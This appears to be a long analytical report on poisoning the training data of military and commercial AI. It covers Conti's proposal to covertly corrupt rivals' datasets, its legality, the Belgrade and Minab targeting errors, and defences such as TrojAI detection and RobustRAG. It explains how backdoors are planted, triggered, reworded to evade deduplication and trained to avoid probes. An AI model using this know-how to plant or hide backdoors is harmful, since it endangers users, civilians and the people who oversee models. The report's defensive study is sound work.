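The claim about cyber defence has the best experimental support. Detectors of malicious software and network attacks learn from data that attackers help to produce, and researchers have poisoned these detectors in tests. The regression paper cited for satellites and logistics, the same one that studied warfarin doses, shows that poisoned data can distort a numerical estimate. That gives some support to the claim about supply forecasts but very little to the one about satellites.

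In the stop-sign experiment, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a sign to fool a normally trained classifier. Hershkovitz hedges by writing of "poisoned or brittle" models, but the experiment involved no data poisoning. The Naval Institute article made the same mistake with the turtle and Tesla examples.

Hershkovitz also goes too far in writing that neither human observers nor redundant sensors can check misclassified objects in space-based surveillance. Nobody can inspect a satellite in person, but an army can compare an optical picture of an airfield with a radar picture, an intercepted message or another company's image. Maven shows such sources together on one screen. Such checks are still harder than checking a locksmith's address, particularly if a single model processes all the pictures.

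The memorandum's chapter on military systems describes no test that measured the effect of poisoning aerial or radar images. The experiments on ordinary photographs and language models make such an attack plausible, but their success rates may not carry over, because radar images contain different kinds of noise and a military developer may have only a few examples of a rare vehicle. In a small dataset, each poisoned image would have more influence on the model, but a person could also look at every image more easily.

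### Strom's comparison of poisoning and evasion

Strom tested how much an attacker has to change in an evasion attack and in a poisoning attack. He simulated two clusters of random points on a plane and used linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, to draw a straight line between them. For a chosen target point, he calculated how far the attacker would have to move the target to get it onto the wrong side of the line (evasion). He then calculated how far the attacker would have to move a single training point so that the retrained line put the unmoved target on the wrong side (poisoning).

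Over 10,000 trials, the poisoning change was on average 164.9 times as large as the evasion change, with a standard deviation of 29.9. The poisoned classifiers were on average 77.5 per cent as accurate as before, so a classifier that had been right 95 per cent of the time would fall to about 74 per cent.

A simpler version with points on a single line suggests where such a large ratio comes from. Suppose the program puts its boundary halfway between the averages of two groups, each with n training points. Moving one point by a distance d moves its group's average by d/n, and the boundary by half of that:

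shift of the boundary = d / 2n.

The attacker has to move the training point 2n times as far as an evasion attack would move the target to shift the boundary by that same distance, where n is the number of points in each group. With 80 points in each group, that is 160 times as far. The ratio depends mainly on the size of the training set, which fits Strom's finding that it did not vary with the distance between the clusters. An attacker who controls m points in the same group needs to move each of them only 2n/m times as far. The figure of 164.9 is therefore not a general measure of how much harder poisoning is than evasion.

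Strom's thesis assumed that the attacker knew all of the training data and the algorithm. Strom noted that an attacker who knew only the distribution behind the data was at a considerable disadvantage, and that attacks on a second type of classifier were less reliable. Any developer who ran a standard test would also notice the large fall in accuracy, whereas such a test would not reveal a backdoor in a large model. Each simulated point had only two coordinates, but an aerial photograph has thousands of pixels or more, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on real images.

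Strom's remarks on camouflage are more useful to a soldier. Researchers usually look for the smallest change that will fool a model, but armies have long made large ones, such as covering a tank with branches. A conspicuous change may be acceptable in war if the enemy already expects camouflage.

### No confirmed case

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an adversary poisoning a military AI system in service. Ginsberg, who thinks the threat is urgent, writes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered data poisoning in its own systems. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports that a US special operations leader warned in August 2026 that AI-enabled deception threatened future operations. The warning is a forecast and does not describe a poisoned model.

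The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. An army might not detect poisoned data in a targeting system, and would have good reasons to keep quiet if it did. But this secrecy is not evidence that poisoning has occurred either. Large numbers of people falsify commercial data, for example on Google Maps. For military data, the public evidence consists of plausible routes, experiments on other systems and accidents caused by errors in records.

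### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. No attacker had planted false data, and no AI was involved.

*State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* attributes the bombing to three failures. The method officers used to locate the arms agency was severely flawed and led them to the wrong building. None of the military or intelligence databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location. Nobody reviewing the target caught either mistake.

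Records had not kept up with the embassy's move. Intelligence officials said in the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* that the main map, from 1997, still showed the embassy at its old site and an unidentified building at its new one. A reviewer checking whether the target was near an embassy would therefore have found nothing wrong. Reviewers usually assumed that an earlier stage had established the target's location.

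Databases that copy one another are not independent checks. Suppose each of three databases has a 10 per cent chance of missing an embassy's move. If they collect their information separately, all three miss it in 0.1 per cent of cases. If two of them copy the third, all three miss it in 10 per cent of cases, and the reviewer still sees three matching records.

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that database shortcomings and procedural errors had let the wrong location go undetected (Tenet, 1999, *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*). The agency had no procedural guidelines for its officers involved in targeting. Two months before the embassy bombing, Tenet had called for databases fit for everyday military use instead of updates whenever a crisis began, according to *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000).

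The case shows that a wrong location can pass through several checks and kill people, but it is weaker evidence that an adversary could arrange such a strike. The strike required two errors, one about the arms agency and one about the embassy, and an attacker would have had to cause both or know that one already existed. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre (1999), who testified at the same hearing as Tenet, said it was the only such failure he knew of in all US strike operations. The campaign had hit about 900 targets.

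### The school in Minab

In a later strike that followed a similar pattern, a US missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The Intercept (2026) reported that at least 175 people died, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore of CNN.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Just Security, at some point between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built between the two, the watchtowers were removed, and the school gained public entrances and a painted sports field. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used that outdated data to create the target coordinates, according to preliminary findings of a US military investigation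 reported by The New York Times (2026).

These findings come from unnamed people who knew about the investigation. In July, three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck its old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Washington had still not released the findings by then. As in Belgrade, the reported cause was an old record that nobody had corrected, with no sign of an attacker.

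In Belgrade, every database used for checking was wrong about the embassy. In Minab, the correct information was public, since satellite pictures showed the school's markings and the school had had an online presence for years. Open data is one of the easiest sources for an adversary to poison, but in Minab it was more accurate than the official record and could have exposed the mistake. An army that excluded open sources for fear of poisoning would lose that check.

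A system such as Maven could make this kind of comparison routine by flagging every target whose official label conflicts with recent pictures. It could also spread an old label faster, because a person can confirm that a yellow box surrounds a building without confirming what the building is for. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such systems can lead to misidentified targets even when a human formally remains in control. The 18th Airborne Corps' leaders want to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If one team made them in sequence, it would have an average of 3.6 seconds for each, which is not enough time to find out when a school separated from a naval base.

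## Poisoning an enemy's AI: proposals and the law

Rival armies' AI systems have similar weaknesses, and some American lawyers have written about exploiting them. The most direct proposal came in June 2025 from Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer then studying at the Army's law school. He argued on Articles of War, a website of West Point's Lieber Institute, that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of its rivals' military AI before any war begins.

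### The covert-action proposal

Conti claims that China and Russia increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting. He argues that corrupting their training data would take few resources, while finding and repairing the damage would take many. A drone trained on the corrupted data might misidentify American vehicles. Even suspected poisoning could help, because commanders who distrust their software may go back to slower human methods.

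He thinks the surest way to plant the poison is to recruit an engineer inside the rival's programme, though this is also the hardest and riskiest. As a sign of the opportunity, he mentions that more than 90 per cent of Chinese students who come to the United States for a doctorate in AI stay afterwards. This barely supports his argument, since a graduate who has stayed in the United States has no access to a Chinese army dataset. Relying on a spy also weakens the claim that poisoning is cheap, because gaining access to a military dataset could account for most of the expense.

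Conti accepts that rivals can poison American systems too. He considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military AI relies on open, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. He sees this as a reason to develop attacks and defences together, but it could equally be a reason not to make poisoning normal practice, since the country with the most exposed data has the most to lose. Conti says that rivals are already developing such attacks but gives no example.

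Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* reported the proposal as fact, stating that the US military "is now deploying" the tactic. It names no operation, unit or official, and nearly all its details match Conti's article, which carried a notice that the views were his own. Conti's article argues for an American programme but is not evidence that one exists, although a secret one may.

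### Title 50 and Title 10

Title 50 of the US Code governs intelligence activities, including covert action, an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Its section *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the President to first decide that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The President must record this decision in a written "finding" that names the agencies involved. In an emergency the President has 48 hours to write the finding, but no finding can approve an action that has already happened. The intelligence committees in Congress must generally receive notice beforehand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*.

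In Conti's plan, an intelligence agency would lead and the Defense Department would provide technical support. He cites as precedent the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, which the military helped carry out under Title 50. The raid shows that intelligence agencies and the military can work together, but President Obama announced it the same night, while planted data might have to stay secret for years.

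Title 10, which governs the armed forces, allows some clandestine operations without a presidential finding. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* lets the defence secretary conduct such operations in cyberspace, including under a military plan approved in anticipation of hostilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that Congress classed them as "traditional military activity" in the defence act for 2019, and the covert-action law exempts traditional military activities. A military cyber unit could therefore add false pictures to a rival army's database under an approved war plan without a finding. Conti's recruited engineer fits Title 50 better, because recruiting a person is not an operation in cyberspace.

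Watford (2023), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, argues that the division between military activity and intelligence collection is outdated because the two are hard to tell apart in cyberspace. For example, an operator who breaks in to copy a dataset may be able to poison it with the same access. Yet whether the operation is classed as military activity or intelligence collection determines who must approve it and how Congress oversees it.

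### International law before a war

*Attacking Big Data*, published in Articles of War by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, considers whether international law would allow the United States to corrupt the data behind China's AI. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states, with exceptions such as self-defence, but Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. A separate rule forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. They argue that under this rule the poisoner's aim matters more than the act of corrupting data. Poisoning meant to dictate China's actions might break the rule, while a carefully limited operation that only slowed its research might not. They find no rule against sabotage as such, but say they are not advocating it.

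One of their own examples shows where this reasoning could fail. They write that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. If false training data caused a comparable disaster, it would be hard to argue that the United States had not used force.

Samuel White of the National University of Singapore, writing for the Lieber Institute in January 2026, is less comfortable with the freedom this leaves. The law of armed conflict starts to apply when a conflict starts, so it rarely covers a state that poisons data years earlier, even if the harm appears during the war. White suggests filling the gap with the Martens Clause, a treaty provision from 1899 that preserves basic humanitarian principles in cases the treaties do not cover. But he acknowledges that, on the orthodox view, the clause also applies only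 in armed conflict.

The gap is narrower for a backdoor than for poison without a trigger, which requires no further act from the attacker. The attacker plants a backdoor in peacetime but presents the trigger during the war, when the rules of armed conflict apply to that act.

### Ruses and perfidy

Armies may generally deceive each other in war. In *Mistakes, Machines and Misinformation*, Marchant quotes the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein's view that such lawful ruses include altering data in the enemy's databases. She also cites another scholar, Jean-François Quéguiner, who says the false data must not cause the enemy to mistake civilians for a lawful target and attack them.

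But the law forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies after falsely leading them to believe that someone is legally protected, for instance by pretending to surrender. Marchant contrasts this with Iraqi tanks in the Gulf War that approached with their turrets pointing backwards, then swung them round to fire. That ruse was lawful because a reversed turret is not a recognised sign of surrender.

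It is unclear whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) considers poison that makes a targeting system classify soldiers as civilians or Red Cross staff. Kwik leans towards the view that only a person can be a victim of perfidy, since a machine just executes its program. The alternative is to treat the system as an extension of the army using it. He finds perfidy easier to argue if a human operator sees the false label and cancels the strike. Awkwardly, his preferred reading means the same false label could be perfidy against an army that keeps a person in charge and a lawful ruse against one that does not.

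Other scholars would narrow the category of ruses. *Liar's war* (2021) argues that treating wartime disinformation as a permissible ruse does not account for the harm it can do to civilians, such as distorting information they need to survive. This concern applies particularly to retrieval sources, because a false shelter location meant to confuse an enemy's planners could also appear in a chatbot's answer to a family looking for safety.

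### Missed tanks and mistaken ambulances

Suppose an enemy has 45 missiles and uses a classifier to find targets in an area with 50 tanks and 20 ambulances. Without poisoning, the classifier marks 45 of the tanks and none of the ambulances. One kind of false training data makes it miss most tanks, and another makes it mark 12 ambulances as tanks. Assume the enemy cannot tell correct marks from false ones, picks marked vehicles at random and hits whatever it fires at.

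| Training data | Tanks marked | Ambulances marked | Tanks hit | Ambulances hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Makes the model miss tanks | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Makes the model take ambulances for tanks | 45 | 12 | about 35.5 | about 9.5 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, making the model miss tanks saves 35 of them and puts no ambulances in danger. Making it mark ambulances as tanks saves only nine or ten tanks, and the enemy destroys as many ambulances. If the enemy had 57 missiles, it could hit every marked vehicle and the false marks would save no tanks, because false targets protect real ones only when missiles are scarce.

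Poisoning an enemy's model to hide tanks from it is probably a lawful ruse, much like camouflage. Some lawyers might call it an attack because it weakens the enemy's military capacity, but Kwik points out that the poisoner could still easily meet an attacker's duties, since the poison makes the enemy's system less violent. Poison that makes tanks look like nothing in particular raises few problems, but making them look like ambulances raises the question of perfidy. An enemy who discovers the trick may also stop trusting the ambulance label and fire on real ambulances.

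Deliberately causing ambulances to be hit is unlawful and may be a war crime, even if the enemy fires the missiles. The poisoner might claim to have wanted only to make the enemy waste missiles, but Kwik proposes inferring intent from the technical features of the poison. Someone who labelled ambulances "tank", for example, could not plausibly claim to have been indifferent to whether they were hit.

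Experts disagree more about poison that makes a model see tanks where there are none, without determining what it will mistake for a tank. According to Kwik, false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake during the Second World War, although the British presumably aimed to draw the bombs away from military targets. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide edited by Dinstein and Arne Willy Dahl, addresses an adversary who foresees that interference will make a weapon strike indiscriminately but does not intend it. That adversary may breach a general duty of care, but the army using the weapon apparently keeps the attacker's duties, such as checking that targets are lawful and weighing likely civilian harm against the military advantage. Kwik would also place those duties on the poisoner, because even a careful army may be unable to find the poison before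 it takes effect.

Kwik's decisive test is whether the poisoner could foresee violence. Most poisoning would fail that test because the enemy chooses when and where to use the model, possibly months or years later. Backdoors are the most likely to pass, since the attacker controls when the error occurs. Conti advises designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Such triggers would reduce the danger to civilians, but under Kwik's test they would also make the United States more clearly responsible for the result.

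An army must still take precautions when it fires, even if an enemy has poisoned its AI. Marchant argues that it could be unlawful for an army to rely on a system it suspects the enemy has infiltrated. Conti expects some rivals to keep using damaged systems anyway, and he counts the resulting misfires as a gain. But a misfired missile that lands in a city may well hit civilians.

### Whether data is an object

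The law forbids attacks on civilian objects, but lawyers disagree about whether data is an object. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide to the law of cyber operations, most of the experts thought it was not, because it is intangible. Israel took the same position in 2020, but accepted that an operation on data can be an attack if it is likely to cause physical damage. France stated in 2019 that the principle of distinction protects civilian data such as bank and medical records.

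The dispute matters little for a dataset that only an army uses, because even if the dataset is an object, it is a military one and therefore a lawful target. A public collection of photographs that armies also download is a harder case. On the Israeli view, corrupting it is not an attack on a civilian object unless physical harm is likely to follow, while on the French view, the principle of distinction could protect the data itself.

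The debate also fits poisoning poorly because it often concerns the destruction of data. Articles of War's *Big Data and Armed Conflict* (2024), for instance, opens with a hypothetical in which Ukrainian officials consider deleting large amounts of data. Someone who adds 250 false documents to a dataset may leave every original intact. Lawyers who regard data as an object would still have to decide whether adding to it counts as damage. White would instead ask whether the corruption foreseeably undermines civilian systems, which avoids the problem but gives no precise rule.

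### Spillover

Poison planted in a closed army dataset may stay there, but on the open web it can reach every developer who collects the same pages, including those in allied countries and in the country that planted it. White adds that the poison can be impossible to remove fully once models have learnt from it. Most unintended victims would not know what to correct, and the poisoner could not tell them without exposing the operation.

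In November 2026 Bresnick and Probasco warned that corrupting data as a military strategy could have "profound implications for civilian usage of data". They also mention reports that Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. It is difficult to poison a commercial model for an enemy alone, because hospitals, allied governments and American companies may be using the same one. Data also moves from civilian to military use, and *Mind the Gap* (2024) warns that limits on computing power or model releases do not stop personal data from contributing to military surveillance and targeting systems.

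The United States could give its own developers a list of poisoned pages to exclude, but allies would need the list too, and each extra copy would make a leak more likely. The list would also miss reworded versions of the pages.

Supporters of offensive poisoning do not appear to have answered Bresnick and Probasco publicly. Conti's earlier article partly answers them, since he would target only systems with a military purpose and use narrow triggers. He concedes that poisoning could erode trust in AI worldwide, but thinks that protecting American troops justifies the risk. Corn and Jensen likewise trust in "precision tools".

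Precise poisoning is hard to achieve. When Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements about capital cities, the models also made mistakes that nobody had planted. A narrow trigger should prevent most everyday harm, but anyone who discovers it can use it against every model that has learnt it, including American ones. The objection that poisoning harms unintended targets is weakest against Conti's riskiest method, recruiting an engineer, because an insider can put the poison into one closed dataset.

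Conti warns that even then, a rival whose poisoned system killed civilians might blame the United States. Kwik notes that the army operating a system is probably the only party able to investigate its failures. Outsiders could do little to check the accusation, and the United States could not fully rebut it without revealing what it had planted.

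## Detecting poisoned data and limiting its effect

Anyone who finds a false entry before a model has trained on it can simply delete the entry. Official advice therefore concentrates on how organisations collect and store data. The fullest guide is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is meant for any organisation that uses AI in its daily work, including defence manufacturers and the owners of national security systems.

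### Before training

The usual precautions each stop some attacks and miss others:

| Precaution | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance records | Anonymous changes to stored data | False entries from a trusted contributor |
| Hashes of the original files | New pictures on a lapsed domain | Files that were already false when the maintainer hashed them |
| Delayed or randomised snapshots | Vandalism timed to the copying of Wikipedia | False edits that look right to the volunteers who review them |
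| Removal of duplicates | Many copies of one poisoned text | Reworded copies, and poison that appears only once |
| Outlier filters | Values or texts unlike the rest of the data | Poison that resembles ordinary data |

The NSA and its partners want provenance records kept in a database that people can add to but not rewrite. Whoever changes an item signs the new version cryptographically, and the original is kept. If a false entry is found later, an investigator can see who added it and check everything else that person touched. But the signature verifies only the signer's identity, so a dishonest labeller can still sign a false label.

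For datasets published as lists of links, the agencies recommend the same hash check that would have discarded most of CC3M's surviving pictures. They also ask maintainers to download the linked data again from time to time and remove or flag whatever has changed. This burdens users less, but an attacker can swap the pictures between checks.

Crawled web pages are harder to protect, because there is no trusted original to hash and nobody reviews the edits. The NSA guide advises organisations that cannot check such data properly not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Taken literally, this would rule out most pretraining, because few organisations could check trillions of tokens. The agencies concede that they cannot prescribe exact filtering methods at this scale and call the work "a best-effort endeavor". They recommend that buyers ask the supplier of a model to certify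 that its training data contained no known compromised data. Limiting the certificate to known compromises makes it much weaker, because a supplier who has barely checked the data can sign it truthfully.

An outlier filter can limit the damage even if the attacker knows about it. In the earlier drug-dose example, 4 false records of 100 mg among 96 genuine ones of 30 mg raised the learned dose to 32.8 mg. If a filter discards every dose above 60 mg, an attacker who knows the limit can enter 60 mg instead, which gives a learned dose of (96 × 30 + 4 × 60) / 100 = 31.2 mg. The attacker would need about ten false records to get back to 32.8 mg. However, the filter also removes the records of any genuine patients who need more than 60 mg, so the model learns nothing about them.

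The agencies' advice to dilute poisoned data is misleading for backdoors. They suggest that, if the poisoned examples are few, developers add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. This works for the drug dose example. But Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents in training sets of very different sizes, so adding clean data should do little against a rare trigger.

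Removing duplicates has also become less useful as a defence. The agencies recommend matching methods that find near-copies as well as exact ones, mainly because repeated text makes models worse. An attacker can now have a language model write the same false claim in 250 different ways for very little money, and the texts may share few phrases for matching software to detect.

### Voting between separately trained models

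A developer can also arrange training so that a few poisoned items cannot determine the result. One method splits the training data into, say, 1,000 partitions, with each item in exactly one of them, and trains a separate model on each partition. All 1,000 models then vote on what each new picture shows.

Suppose 620 models vote "carrier" and 380 vote "lorry". A poisoned picture sits in one partition, so it can change at most one vote. Each model that switches takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead of 240 by two. After 120 switches the vote is 500 to 500, and if ties go to the leader, the answer is still "carrier". The attacker has to change 121 partitions. In general, an answer is certain to survive changes to

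(leader's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2 partitions, rounded down.

This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned pictures contain, because the calculation assumes that a single bad item can take over a whole model. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. The protection is weakest for difficult pictures, where the vote is close. For example, a vote of 520 to 480 is protected against only 20 changed partitions. If the software assigns items to partitions by their content, altering an existing picture may move it to another partition and so affect two models.

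The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained on only a thousandth of the data. If a developer has 300 photographs of a rare vehicle, at least 700 of the 1,000 models are trained without any of them, but their votes still count when the vehicle appears. The developer also has to store all the models and run every one of them on each picture.

These drawbacks explain why developers do not use the method for large language models. If a developer split the 11 trillion tokens in the estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite into 1,000 partitions, each would hold 11 billion. At about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 550 million parameters, so the developer would get a thousand very weak models instead of one with 520 billion parameters. Voting is also awkward for text, because two models can give the same correct answer in different words.

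The NSA guide recommends a looser version, which relies on a consensus among several distinct models, only some of which are affected by the poison. As with the Pentagon's language models, this offers little protection if all the models learnt from the same web pages.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

Many organisations buy or download a model without seeing its training data, so they can only examine the model itself. The largest effort to develop tools for this was TrojAI, a programme that the research agency of the US intelligence community, IARPA, announced in 2019. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe how research teams submitted detection software, which government evaluators ran on models the teams had not seen. ("Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.)

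The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the defender has similar clean and poisoned models for comparison. In a large model, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to detect this way. Trigger inversion works backwards from the output. For an image classifier, the software might search for a small patch that makes the classifier label every kind of picture "lorry". Such a patch may be the trigger. This approach did better as models grew, but it takes far more computing.

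Triggers made of words are particularly hard to search for. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token phrases, and software that tested a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all. Practical methods narrow the search, but a trigger can also be a topic or a turn in a conversation, with no fixed wording. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's language models because there are so many possible inputs and new attacks are so subtle.

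The results on smaller language models were mixed. The evaluators scored detectors by the chance that they rated a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a 2024 round, four teams' best detectors scored 1 on models whose backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Only 12 models were in this second group, so the exact scores mean little. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors typically lowered the scores by less than 0.05.

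A weak backdoor can still do harm. It needs fewer poisoned examples than a strong one, and an attacker who can present the trigger many times may not mind if the backdoor usually fails. A detector that finds only strong backdoors could therefore miss the kind that a patient attacker would choose.

Detectors also raised false alarms on models that nobody had attacked. A classifier trained on images that show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. They make sabotage harder to prove, but users would still want to know about them. If an army's model recognises enemy carriers by a red star, the army has the same problem whether the enemy painted the stars as a trick or as ordinary markings.

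An analyst may not be able to identify a trigger even after software has recovered it. In a 2024 competition, researchers from the programme used image-generating software to make recovered triggers easier to recognise, then asked people to pick the right description of each from eight options. People identified a clownfish 92 per cent of the time but a wood-grain texture only 5 per cent of the time, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

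Microsoft's 2026 scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on models' tendency to memorise training examples. A poisoned model may therefore reproduce some of the poison when it generates text freely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the scanner tries to extract memorised examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks the strings by how closely their effects on the model's output and internal attention resemble a trigger's. Microsoft evaluated the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It mainly finds fixed triggers and does not guarantee detection.

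*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a separate test that suggests what the scanner might miss. A backdoored model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt. Its trigger was an obsessive way of talking about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession. The test did not run the whole scanner, and a tone of voice has no fixed string for a model to memorise, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary trigger phrases. More sampling might help. At the same rate, 10,000 texts would include about 20 related ones, although an analyst would still have to notice what they had in common.

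A search for a backdoor may not need to find the exact trigger. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also set off backdoors in language models, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This gives a search more chances to succeed. It also makes it harder to build the kind of backdoor Conti hopes for, which responds only to a narrow military trigger. A careful attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that merely resemble the trigger, but this takes extra work and more control over the training data.

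Defenders can also monitor a model's internal signals while it runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses these signals to estimate whether a backdoor is active. In TrojAI's tests on language models, the best probes scored 0.998 on average when the planted response came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it came at a random point later. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a probe that scored above 0.99 on experimental models without information about the trigger. An attacker who knows which probe the defender uses may be able to train a backdoor that avoids it.

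No one has properly tested any of these methods on the largest models. TrojAI evaluated language models with up to about seven billion parameters, and Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion.

Once a model is in use, its operator can monitor its performance. The NSA's rule of thumb is that a slow decline suggests ordinary drift as the training data becomes outdated, while an abrupt change suggests an attack. An attacker can evade this check by adding poison gradually, and monitoring does not reveal a dormant backdoor.

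### Removing what a model has learnt

If developers know which source was poisoned, they can retrain the model without it. This is the most dependable repair, but it requires good provenance records and enough money for another training run. Most research is therefore on cheaper ways to remove a backdoor from a finished model.

One of TrojAI's methods, Selective Amnesia, first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until it can no longer perform its task and the backdoor no longer works. It then restores the task by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples. The defender does not need to know the trigger. Other methods delete parameters that seem to serve the backdoor, or reject suspicious inputs.

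The programme graded these repairs with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

- A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair.
- C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on clean data before and after.

A repair's fidelity is the proportion by which it reduces the attack success rate, multiplied by the proportion of accuracy it preserves. A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 95 to 19 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In a test on image classifiers, deleting parameters scored 0.52 and left an attack success rate of 24 per cent. Correcting the classifier's internal signals as each picture passed through scored 0.97 and left a rate of 7 per cent.

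That score is impressive, but 7 per cent can still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, as with Hu and colleagues' agents. The method was also trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and was given examples of the poisoned pictures, which a defender facing a new attacker would not have. In another test, using reference pictures from a different subject raised the attack success rate from 18 to 29 per cent.

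Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. The best-known failure for language models comes from the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which planted behaviour persisted through safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that ordinary safety training does not dependably clean a model, but adds that a specialised form of adversarial training, done without knowledge of the trigger, improved removal in the models tested. Hu and colleagues' agents kept a planted command through all their clean training, which supports the conclusion about ordinary safety training.

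A developer who disables the part of a model that responds to a trigger may leave the triggered behaviour intact. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They found internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing other features further along in the model did stop the change.

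The opposite can happen too, if training stops the behaviour but leaves the model able to recognise the trigger. To tell these cases apart, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) taught agents to announce that they had noticed a trigger, such as a particular city in the user's location, before carrying out the planted task. If an agent still makes the announcement after a clean-up but no longer carries out the task, the backdoor is only partly gone, and a little further training might bring it back.

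### Checking retrieved documents

Operators of retrieval systems can limit a poisoned document's influence by having the model answer from each document separately and taking the most common answer. In the earlier example about when a bridge opened, two of the five fetched passages give the true year, 1932, one poisoned passage gives 1935, and two give no year. The system would therefore answer 1932, by two votes to one. In Zou and colleagues' tests, where the model read all the passages in one prompt, a single poisoned passage led it to give the attacker's answer almost half the time. Voting has limits, however. In the bridge example, a second poisoned passage would produce a tie, and a third would make 1935 the most common answer.

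RobustRAG, a defence built on this idea, comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes, as long as the number of poisoned passages stays within a set limit. Xu and colleagues report that it could guarantee correct answers to 69 to 71 per cent of the questions in a multiple-choice test, and to 31 to 38 per cent when the questions had no answer choices.

Reading passages separately is poorly suited to questions that require facts from two documents, as many in HotpotQA do. When Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, it answered 5 per cent of questions correctly under attack. A smaller rerun with the same setting gave 53 per cent, and a better setting gave 67 per cent. They could not explain the difference, so the size of the loss in accuracy is unclear. The method is also slow because it needed more than 30 language model calls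 per question.

A system can instead give more weight to trusted sources. If an established newspaper counts for three votes and an unknown website for one, the newspaper outvotes two unknown sites but loses to five. An attacker can register five domains for very little money. Counting all of one owner's sites as a single source would help, but the system has to identify who owns each site.

Three newer methods try to recognise the poison itself. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an encoder the question alone, then the question with each document, and records how each document shifts the encoder's internal numbers. It subtracts the shift that all the documents share, finds a central point called the geometric median, and discards documents that lie far from it. Like the ordinary median in the radio mast example, this point stays near the values for the clean documents as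 long as fewer than half of the documents are poisoned.

Munir and colleagues' TRIS applies up to three checks. It groups the documents by meaning and keeps the largest group, and it removes documents whose opening words nearly repeat the question. An optional third check uses a language model to test whether a document contradicts what the model learned in training.

TRACE, a token-influence method from Chen and colleagues, calculates which words in each document most push the model towards an answer. It raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several documents. It does not remove anything, so it has no attack success rate of its own.

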